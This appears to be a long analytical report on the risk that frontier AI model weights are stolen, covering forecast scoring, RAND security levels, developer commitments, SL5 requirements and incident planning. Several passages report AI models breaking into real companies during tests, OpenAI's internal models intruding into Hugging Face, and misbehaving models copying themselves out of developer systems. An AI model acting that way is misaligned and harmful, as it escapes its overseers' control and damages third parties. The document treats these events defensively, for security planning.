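Ablon and Bogart present the arguments for and against disclosing software flaws without taking a side. If others rarely find the same flaw, a government that keeps it secret exposes the public to little extra risk. But rediscovery sometimes happens, and if an adversary finds the flaw, everyone who uses the software is exposed to an attack that the government could have prevented. A developer of frontier models has a particular interest in disclosure because it can install a fix at once and has an unusually valuable file to protect.

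For attacks on the models themselves, the balance currently favours warning developers privately and then publishing. There are few developers, they can change their APIs quickly, and the published methods are still far from producing a usable copy. This would change if someone found a practical method for extracting a whole model that no API change could block without making the product useless. The finder would then have good reason to tell the developers and governments, and to publish only that such a method exists.

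Researchers could also publish more about failed attacks. CIRG urges AI companies to report which cryptographic systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they spent on each. Similar reports from the companies on parameter extraction would tell assessors a great deal while giving attackers little they could use. The absence of a published attack is much stronger evidence that extraction is hard when capable teams have spent months trying to find one.

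## Scoring published forecasts against events

Forecasters usually check a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability $p$ that someone gave and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. If a theft happens, a forecaster who said 30 percent scores 0.49 and one who said 90 percent scores 0.01. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.09 and 0.81. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

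The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the chance is 30 percent. Saying so gives an expected score of

$$0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$$

Saying 10 percent to sound confident, or 50 percent to sound cautious, would raise it to 0.25.

At least one forecast about leaked weights can already be scored. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 users of the forecasting site estimated the chance that the weights of OPT-175B, a Meta language model, would become public through a leak or hack by the start of 2023. Their median forecast was 1 percent. No leak occurred, so the forecast scored 0.0001. But another Meta model, LLaMA, leaked about two months after the deadline, so the 1 percent would have been a badly misleading measure of Meta's control over its models. The score also shows little skill, because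 assuming that nothing would happen would have worked just as well.

### When a theft may have gone unseen

A Brier score needs a known outcome, but the victims of an intrusion may not know it happened. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own tests and found three occasions on which Claude had broken into a real company. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that two of the companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Three companies are too few to show how often an AI developer would notice an intruder, but counting silence as proof of no intrusion would have been wrong for two of them.

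The simplest remedy is to forecast something that people can observe. One example is *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier AI developer before 2030?* on Manifold, a site where users bet play money. If a theft in 2028 came to light only in 2031, the answer would be no. The outcome will be clear, but the score will measure how well people predicted a public accusation rather than a theft. Another Manifold market, *Which AI 2027 predictions will be* (2025), avoids questions that nobody can resolve accurately, such as whether OpenAI has a secret model. That is sensible for a betting site, but it leaves out secret thefts, which may matter most to a developer.

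An assessor who wants to score the theft itself can keep the score provisional. If $r$ is the assessor's current probability that the theft happened, the expected score is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2$$

In an earlier example, silence lowered the probability of a theft by an intelligence service only from 20 to 18 percent. With $r$ at 18 percent, a 30 percent forecast has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.09 if the assessor assumed no theft. The formula gives the best score to whoever agrees with the assessor, so it can't be used to detect the assessor's errors, but it shows how far the score could still move. Since state intrusions can go undiscovered for years, it makes sense to set dates for reopening the question, perhaps one, three and five years after the deadline.

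### The security forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. Dean (2025) explained the scenario's security assumptions in *Security Forecast*, under which China obtains the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027.

Dean adapted RAND's security levels into "weights security levels", WSL1 to WSL5. At each level, a company has a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal its weights in under two months. Dean's definition is more precise than RAND's, since RAND says only that a system can probably stop such attackers.

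Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in December 2024, largely on the assumption that about 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights. Google, as an older and larger company, might already have been at WSL3. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of employees with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

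Dean expected little improvement in security in 2025, because broad access helped research and DeepSeek's open models had reduced the advantage of secrecy. Dean expected models to begin speeding up AI research noticeably in 2026, giving companies a reason to reach WSL3, which would still not reliably stop a state. Dean also cited an anonymous poll at a security workshop showing a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

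The theft is not yet due, but some of the steps before it are.

| What Dean expected | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies restrict high-bandwidth connections out of data centres | 2026 | Anthropic reported preliminary limits in May 2025 |
| Leading American companies reach WSL3 | 2026 | Doubtful |
| China starts to unify its AI companies in one national effort | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
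| China obtains the leading American model's weights | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| The US government finds out | Within a month of the theft | Not yet due |
| China reaches WSL5, a few months before the United States | Late 2027 | Not yet due |

The "doubtful" comes from the AI Futures Project itself, which wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents and so did not seem to deserve the SL3 label, although the security of the weights alone might be better. An incident in July also suggests weak general security. A security startup called Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets. That is plausible for source code and research ideas, but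 an employee's account does not necessarily give access to the weights.

The two assumptions that look wrong affect the forecast in opposite directions. Weaker security than Dean assumed makes an early theft easier, but the lack of a unified Chinese programme makes China less likely to put its full resources into a theft. Together, they don't establish whether the theft will come sooner or later than Dean modelled.

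#### How the date has moved

AI Futures Project has not published a new date for the theft, but it has repeatedly revised its view of how fast AI is progressing. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The August update raised this to between 70 and 90 percent.

If "early 2027" means February, the theft comes 22 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 22 months become

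$$\frac{22}{0.65} \approx 34 \text{ months}$$

which moves the date to February 2028. At 70 to 90 percent, it falls between about April and November 2027. This conversion is crude, because a spy agency's preparations needn't speed up or slow down with AI research.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI appeared to be speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. They now expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If a company trains one soon, they think China could probably steal the training method and "maybe even the model weights". This is a more cautious claim about the weights than the scenario made, but it covers only China's ability to steal them, not when a theft would happen.

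The outside forecasting group FutureSearch thought from the start that the scenario's dates were too early. It notes that several of the scenario's authors moved towards its view during 2025, and that two moved back in early 2026. These revisions mostly followed evidence about the speed of AI progress, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone can steal weights.

Dean gave no probability for the theft, so his forecast can't be given a Brier score. The absence of a known theft by the middle of 2027 wouldn't prove the forecast wrong either, because a scenario isn't a set of its authors' median dates. Lifland, one of the authors, put his median date for a superhuman AI programmer at 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

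### Aschenbrenner's warnings

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", said the leading companies' security was far too weak to stop a state, and argued for protecting weights as state secrets. He also warned that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

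That deadline passed in June 2026, and no public evidence settles whether the warning came true. The Chinese government may have obtained important methods without anyone announcing it. Strong Chinese models don't prove that it did, because distillation and independent research could also explain them. The essay also didn't define "key breakthrough" precisely enough to ensure that two graders would agree. The warning was about know-how, so even a confirmed leak would not show that anyone could steal the weights.

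A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* shows why prose forecasts are hard to grade. The scorecard acknowledges that one of Aschenbrenner's claims, read narrowly, means only that the very best models stay proprietary, which is still true. It grades a broader reading because the essay's case for treating weights as state secrets depends on that reading. Both readings are defensible, so the grade partly reflects which one the grader chose.

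### Open questions on weight theft

Forecasting sites have questions with firmer rules, though few people have answered them. Metaculus asks whether anyone will steal or leak the weights of any AI system from a frontier developer before 2030. In December 2024, six forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* put the chance at 57 percent. By August 2025, the figure on *Forecasting AI Futures* was 68 percent. If the group was still about that small, one newcomer could account for much of the increase. The question also counts leaks, so a careless employee could make it resolve "yes" without any attack.

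Manifold has a narrower question, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its private models have been stolen by hackers?*, which has a deadline at the end of 2026 and counts only Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The other question due at the end of 2026 is Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July 2026 incident took any OpenAI weights?*, which had drawn 14 forecasters by September. The incident was an intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which Hugging Face announced on 16 July. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts it.

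| Event | Latest published probability | Deadline | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak from any frontier developer | 68% (August 2025) | End of 2029 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| One of four companies announces a theft | 41% (May 2026) | End of 2026 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Confirmation that OpenAI's models took its weights | 7% (September 2026) | End of 2026 | 0.86 | 0.005 |

The 41 percent forecast was hard to justify even in May. A company can announce a theft only if one happens and the company notices it, and even then it may prefer to say nothing. If half of all thefts led to an announcement, a 41 percent chance of an announcement would imply an 82 percent chance of a theft. If only a third did, the chance of a theft would have to exceed 100 percent. Two traders, both apparently automated, made a similar argument and estimated 18 and about 25 percent.

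One of those traders also cited Dean's model, which had the theft happening in 2027, not 2026. When one forecast draws on another, their agreement is not independent evidence.

The figure is also out of date. If the risk were spread evenly over the seven months after May, the passage of time alone would have lowered the probability from 41 percent to about 6 percent by 5 December. Nobody appears to have announced a qualifying theft. If that is still true at the end of the year, the May price will score 0.17 and the trader who said 18 percent will score 0.03.

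The annual *State of AI Report* makes a bolder prediction for 2027, that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading developer (*AI predictions for 2027*, 2026). The report gives no probability, but it has graded 69 of its earlier predictions and counts 33 of them, or 48 percent, as hits. That hit rate is a poor estimate of the probability of this theft because the earlier predictions covered topics as varied as chip companies and hit songs, and many were much more likely to come true.

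### RAND's distillation ratings

In 2024, RAND rated the feasibility of distillation at 2 for OC4 attackers (a 20 to 40 percent chance of success) and 3 for OC5 attackers (40 to 60 percent). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that by September 2026, American agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. RAND's ratings therefore appear to have been too low.

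But RAND counted a single operation as a success only if it helped the attacker towards the weights. None of these campaigns did on a literal reading, though all of them may have on a looser reading that counts a useful imitation. A forecast of 30 percent, the middle of RAND's OC4 range, would score 0.09 for each campaign on the literal reading and 0.49 on the looser one. The middle of the OC5 range would score 0.25 on either reading.

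The number of attempts matters too. If six companies each made one independent attempt with a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was between 74 and 95 percent. Given the ratings, a few successes are therefore to be expected. Success in all six cases would be much more surprising, but companies appear in a government advisory because they collected a great many answers. Suppose that 20 companies had tried and only these six had succeeded. A forecast of 30 percent would have been exactly right, with an average score of 0.21 over all 20 attempts. Someone who saw only the six successes would score the same forecast at 0.49.

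RAND's attacker classes also don't fit AI companies well, and the accused companies queried models whose answers were much more useful for training other models than those available in 2024. An assessor should therefore not count RAND's ratings as a failed forecast, but should give a capable AI company much better odds of collecting useful answers today than those ratings suggest.

### What a quiet record can teach

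Nevo's view on parameter extraction is even harder to grade. In 2024, Nevo considered it plausible that someone would be able to extract all of a model's weights through its API within a few years. The best public result so far is the extraction of a single block with random weights, so this hasn't happened, but too little time has passed to count Nevo's view as wrong.

Suppose "plausible" meant a 20 percent chance of success by the end of 2029, and a sceptic said 2 percent. If nobody succeeds by then, the sceptic will score better, with 0.0004 to Nevo's 0.04. But both thought failure was more likely than success, so the result will do little to show whose reasoning was sounder.

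A simple calculation shows how slowly such evidence builds up. One forecaster puts the yearly chance of a weight theft at 10 percent and another at 30 percent. If every theft became public at once, each quiet year would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. After nine quiet years the factor would be

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^9 \approx 9.6$$

which is fairly strong evidence. Now suppose that only one theft in ten ever becomes public. The two forecasters would then expect a public case in 1 and 3 percent of years, and it would take about 110 quiet years to build up the same evidence.

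The public record is therefore far too short to rank these forecasters, or to show whether 10 or 30 percent is nearer the truth. It is long enough, though, to correct forecasts of the steps that come before a theft. Within 20 months of Dean's forecast, outsiders could see that Anthropic had limited its outgoing traffic earlier than expected and that China had not unified its AI companies. A forecaster who gives a probability for each such step, as well as for the theft, can find out within a year or two which assumptions need correcting.

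## Choosing protections while feasibility is uncertain

A developer can't wait for forecasters to agree before choosing protections, because some take years to build. It needs to estimate both the probability of a theft and each protection's lead time, the time between deciding on the protection and having it working.

### Why lead time matters

Suppose the chance that someone steals a developer's weights is 5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third, if nobody has stolen them before. A protection that would stop every such attack takes two years to build. All these numbers are invented. If the developer starts now, the chance that it loses the weights before the protection works is

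$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.145$$

or 14.5 percent. If it waits for a warning, and one arrives at the end of the first year, the protection won't work until the end of the third. The chance of a loss over the three years is then

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.316$$

or 31.6 percent, the same as if the developer had never built the protection. The warning came before the two most dangerous years and was still too late to help in either of them. A planner who looks only at this year's 5 percent will therefore start too late. For a protection that takes two years, the figure to look at is the 20 percent expected when it would begin to work.

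Starting early isn't always better, though, because strong protection slows research. Suppose that losing the weights would cost $10 billion and that each year of working under the protection costs $1 billion. Starting now instead of after the warning means one more year of working under it. It also lowers the chance of a loss by 17.1 percentage points, which is worth $1.71 billion on average, so the developer should start now. If the protection took only one month to build, and nothing else changed, waiting would be the better choice:

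| Time to build | Chance of loss, starting now | Chance of loss, waiting for the warning | Average value of starting now | Extra cost of starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 14.5% | 31.6% | $1.71 billion | $1 billion |
| One month | 0.4% | 5.8% | $0.54 billion | $1 billion |

Waiting still carries more risk in the second row, but the developer can act on the warning before the risk has grown much. If a measure is quick to install but burdensome to keep in place, planners can therefore wait for evidence of a threat before adopting it. They can't do that with a new building or a new kind of chip, because those take too long to make.

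The figure in the second row also applies only if a warning comes. If the thief is an intelligence service, there may be no warning. A developer that waits for one would then face the full 31.6 percent, no matter how quickly it could have acted.

### What the leading developers have committed to

A developer can prepare from the start for the worst plausible attacker, or it can strengthen its security as tests show its models becoming more dangerous. It can also wait for evidence of an attack, or begin with measures that are worth having however feasible copying is estimated to be. Large developers combine these approaches.

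#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. This policy avoids spending heavily on models that could do little harm, but a model may reach a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

That happened at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August, the company determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability, and in September *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was OpenAI's first model at that level. Many training and testing jobs could not yet meet the stricter security rules, so they stayed on hold while engineers moved them to better-isolated systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training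 and an indefinite hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models rather than stop thieves, but a developer that tied its defences against theft to model capability could face the same choice between halting work and continuing without protection.

OpenAI also waited for evidence before extending its monitoring of training runs. Before its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

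OpenAI's 2025 framework was vague about preventing model theft. Nevo observed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A critic asked in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a theft would mean OpenAI had failed to meet its own standard.

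#### Anthropic

Anthropic has been more explicit, and its policy has changed more. From 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated that commitment. Version 2.2 also narrowed the range of threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic's record of the changes, it now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

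A rewrite in February 2026 went further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development if it couldn't have the required safeguards ready in time, and now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. In its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly SL4 security once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. But it does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own.

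Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Theft strengthens this argument somewhat. If three companies have equally capable models, a thief will probably choose the one with the weakest security, so SL4 at one company may change only whose weights the thief takes. This reasoning fails for a company whose model is clearly ahead of the rest, because a thief can't get an equally capable model from another company.

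The recommendation follows the worst-plausible-attacker policy. It calls for defences against the strongest plausible actors who are not bound by credible rules, and for controls that even a company's chief executive can't get around.

Anthropic's models could also pass the capability level at which the company recommends SL4 before it has finished more ordinary security work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It also lists broad security improvements, which it calls "leveling up across the board", and aims to complete only a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027.

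#### Google DeepMind

Nevo reports that Google DeepMind, under version 2.0 of its framework, planned SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates, insiders or states. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so an assessor should check the current level.

| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers outside the commitment | Main change in 2025 and 2026 |
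|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with biological or chemical weapons; automated research | Sophisticated or state-recruited insiders; targeted state operations | More insiders excluded (May 2025); SL4 recommended for the industry, not promised alone (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Not specified in the 2025 framework | Stricter isolation and monitoring (August 2026); framework to be revised |
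| Google DeepMind | Help in causing mass casualties | Syndicates, insiders and states, under version 2.0 | Framework revised after version 2.0 |

#### Measures that help on any estimate

Some measures are worth taking whether the chance of theft is 2 percent or 40 percent. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed on prioritizing modern, well-run basic security, which lets staff see and control what happens on the company's systems, and confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in use. RAND thought confidential computing was not yet ready for commercial service, however. RAND also advises companies to keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to let staff work with them through interfaces that make copying difficult. With such interfaces, the dispute about how many employees should have access matters less.

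In 2024, Anthropic also planned to place fake weight files on its network. No employee has a reason to open one, so any attempt strongly suggests an intruder. These traps are quick to set up and make waiting for a warning less dangerous.

### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

A company can still largely trust its software at SL3, but at SL4 RAND expects it to rely on hardware for the most important protections, because a state may know of many software flaws that defenders don't. Relying on hardware could mean rebuilding parts of a data centre.

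| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Isolated systems, with hardware limits on output | A completely isolated network |
| Suppliers | Audited hardware and approved software only | In-house or from an extremely reliable source |
| People | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Supervised access for everyone; personal protection for key staff |
| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |

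Adding layers of protection helps because an attacker must defeat all of them. If a state had an even chance of defeating each layer, it would get through four layers about 6 percent of the time and eight about 0.4 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently, which they would not if a single administrator could switch off all eight.

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from leading AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published its first draft standard. It concentrates on whatever developers must start years ahead:

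- Buildings must meet many of the requirements for rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle secrets, including shielding against stray signals.
- AI chips need to protect the weights even when an intruder controls the computer around them. Current chips fall short, and manufacturers need years to add such features.
- The company must vet and monitor staff according to their access. The draft leaves open whether a private company can do this well enough without government help.
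- Machines that hold the weights must sit in enclaves, each within a single building. Staff must carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted storage devices.

The drafters acknowledge that the last requirement could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The network also has no outside connections, so it suits a model that only the developer's own staff use. RAND wrote in 2024 that running a commercial service at SL5 would need further research and development.

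#### How long it would take

In 2024, RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Nevo later wrote that if the United States' security depended on SL5 tomorrow, the country would still be years away from reaching it. He proposed a national programme lasting two to three years, which would start with small pilot sites before building full-scale secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) set a goal of making SL5 available to American companies within three years. The target in the 2026 draft is 2028 or 2029.

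Anthropic was more doubtful in May 2026. It postponed the first phase of its study of isolated networks and said it was sceptical that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done little on the corresponding physical security. Nobody in this group expects SL5 before 2028, a year or more after Anthropic thinks its models might automate research.

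Both Nevo and the task force therefore recommend building the option first. A developer would prepare the slow parts now and switch to full SL5 only if it became necessary, which the task force wants companies to be able to do within six months. In the opening example, suppose the developer prepares for two years, receives a warning at the end of the second, and has full protection six months later. Its chance of a loss over the three years is

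$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 \times \sqrt{0.80} \approx 0.235$$

or 23.5 percent. That is worse than switching the protection on as soon as it is ready (14.5 percent) but better than starting only after the first warning (31.6 percent). If no threat appears, the developer has paid for the preparation but not for years of slower research.

#### How much research would slow down

Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow research, although this may matter more to companies than the cost of construction. RAND's experts disagreed widely about it. Anthropic has put most of its effort on the prototype into running real work in it to measure lost productivity, but has released no figure. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, but this doesn't measure how much isolated networks would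 slow researchers.

### The case against heavy protection

Critics of heavy protection can argue that it blocks only one of several ways to get a model's abilities. A rival can also distil whatever the developer sells, use know-how leaked by staff, or turn to an open model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* tested freely available models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks and found them behind the best closed models but often still worryingly capable. If anyone can download a nearly as dangerous model within months, protecting the original delays access to such abilities only by those months.

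Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. In the opening example, starting the protection now lowers the chance of a theft by 17.1 percentage points, which saves an average of

$$0.171 \times 6 \approx 1.0 \text{ month}$$

of lead. But if the protection slows research by 10 percent for the year it is running, the developer loses 1.2 months to competitors who work at full speed. A company that cared only about its lead would do better without it. Any slowdown above about 8.6 percent would tip the balance that way.

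This argument is strong for a model that the developer already sells and that open models will soon match, but much weaker in other cases. If a developer keeps a model for internal use, outsiders can't distil it through a public API. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to keep their most valuable models internal because those models will do the company's own research. For the same reason, their draft also treats the models' outputs as secrets.

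Guarding weights is still useful even if know-how leaks, because many actors who could run stolen weights could not train a frontier model themselves. Weights are also easier to defend than ideas, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, uses this point to argue for a dedicated security standard.

The calculation about lead also leaves out misuse. A stolen model can still be misused after better ones appear. If open models will enable the same misuse six months later, protection still gives governments and companies six months to prepare, though the value of that time depends on whether they use it.

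Thiergart and colleagues write that many of the heavy protections against theft would also hinder an intruder who wanted to sabotage a model, or a misbehaving model that tried to copy itself out of the developer's systems. After the events of July 2026, a developer may want some of these protections for that reason alone.

A model's protection should depend on which capabilities it has that freely available models lack. A developer could apply the strongest measures to its most capable internal models, which rivals are least able to replicate through distillation or replace with open models, and relax them as open models catch up. Preparing to adopt SL5 later is easier to justify than operating under it today, because the case for preparing rests on a risk several years away, while the benefits of operating under SL5 now would have to outweigh an immediate slowdown.

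### Who should decide and who should check

A developer will tend to choose too little protection even if it calculates correctly. Nevo argues that this is because the company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and because spending on security puts it behind competitors that don't spend on it. Suppose the company would bear $2 billion of the $10 billion loss in the opening example, and other people would bear the rest. Starting now would then be worth $342 million to the company, which is below the $1 billion cost, so it would wait. Starting now would still be worth $1.71 billion to society as a whole.

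This is the usual case for outside rules. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a regime needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Regimes that neglected any of these had more gaps in security. The study then rates four approaches for AI:

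| Approach | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | A new institute in the US Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the US government | The General Services Administration | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium, if companies form one | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
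| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. A voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements mild enough for companies to join. Legal standards could be stricter, but Congress would first have to pass a law, which would add to the lead time. Requiring authorisation for government sales would need only new purchasing rules, so it could probably begin sooner, but it would not cover developers willing to give up government business.

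Rule-makers also need a standard to enforce. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from FAI, another American think tank, found gaps in the existing standards, including weak protection against stray signals and monitoring methods that may not cope with the volume of traffic in AI data centres. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a separate government framework for AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises NIST's own draft guidance, which warns that attackers could intercept traffic between sites that train a model together. Because several drafts are in progress, a company that says it meets "the standard" should specify which one it means.

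Private auditors could check most measures up to SL3, such as who has access and whether staff install updates. Above SL3, governments probably have to take part, because only they know what the strongest states can do. The legal regime that Mitch and colleagues describe would include government break-in tests for this reason. Nevo wants American intelligence and military agencies to run such tests every three months, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. Companies might reasonably worry about giving any government that much access to their secrets. As a compromise, the testers could try to reach dummy files with the same size and protection as the real weights.

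### Planning for a loss

No developer can recall stolen weights, so it should decide beforehand what it will do in the first hours and weeks after a theft.

The first decision is who may disconnect the affected systems. FAI warns that the value of lost computing time complicates containment decisions. A manager who would have to halt an expensive training run may want to wait for proof, but at high transfer speeds the weights could be copied out within minutes. It is better to give the security team that authority in advance.

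The developer also needs to find out what the intruder took or changed. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could show that someone had tampered with the original, but it would not reveal a copy elsewhere. If the records can't rule out a theft, the developer should plan as though one happened.

The developer should then tell the government and other developers, who may face the same attacker. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classifies the unauthorised removal of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident", a category that also includes certain kinds of serious harm. With a shared definition like this, lawyers would not have to debate whether to report a theft while the thief is already using the model.

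The rest of the plan depends on what the model can do. If it is very good at finding software flaws, the developer can give defenders early access to it so they can fix the flaws first. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, health authorities and suppliers of dangerous materials need to know which kinds of misuse have become easier. The developer will learn much of this from its own tests, so it can prepare the warnings before any theft. The plan also depends on who the likely thief is, because an intelligence service that keeps the weights to itself leaves more time for these measures than a gang that sells them.

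### Signs that should change the plan

A developer will respond faster if it agrees in advance on the warning signs and how to respond to them. Detection can still be slow, as a 2026 incident at Anthropic shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, though those weeks would have mattered far more than the 90 minutes to a thief working quickly.

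| Sign | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recovers several successive layers of a trained model through an ordinary API | Parameter extraction is becoming practical | Restrict what the API returns at once; revise the estimate |
| Someone opens a fake weight file | An intruder or a disloyal employee is looking for the weights | Disconnect the weight servers and investigate |
| A state's hacking tools leak | Criminals may soon have methods that only states had | Install fixes within days; rate criminal groups as more capable |
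| Another developer confirms a theft | The same method may work elsewhere | Check for it immediately; bring forward SL4 and the option for SL5 |
| A company that used to query a model heavily stops, but keeps pace with it | It may have the weights, or have found another teacher | Look for signs of a theft; don't treat this as proof |
| Tests show a model close to automating research | The value of stealing it is about to rise | Switch on prepared protections before the model is in wide internal use |
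| An open model matches the guarded one on dangerous tasks | Guarding the weights now prevents less misuse | Move money and staff to newer models |
| A prototype shows that isolation barely slows research | Strong protection costs less than feared | Start building it sooner |

Tests by hired attackers provide the most direct evidence, and RAND's SL4 measures include attempts to remove the weights. A successful attack calls for a larger response than a failed one. Suppose a developer is 60 percent confident that its defences are strong. Suppose also that a skilled team would fail 90 percent of the time against strong defences and 30 percent of the time against weak ones. The developer's confidence should rise to about 82 percent if the team fails and fall to about 18 percent if it succeeds. After a successful attack, the developer should fix the flaw, look for others like it, and assume that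 a real attacker could already have used the same route.
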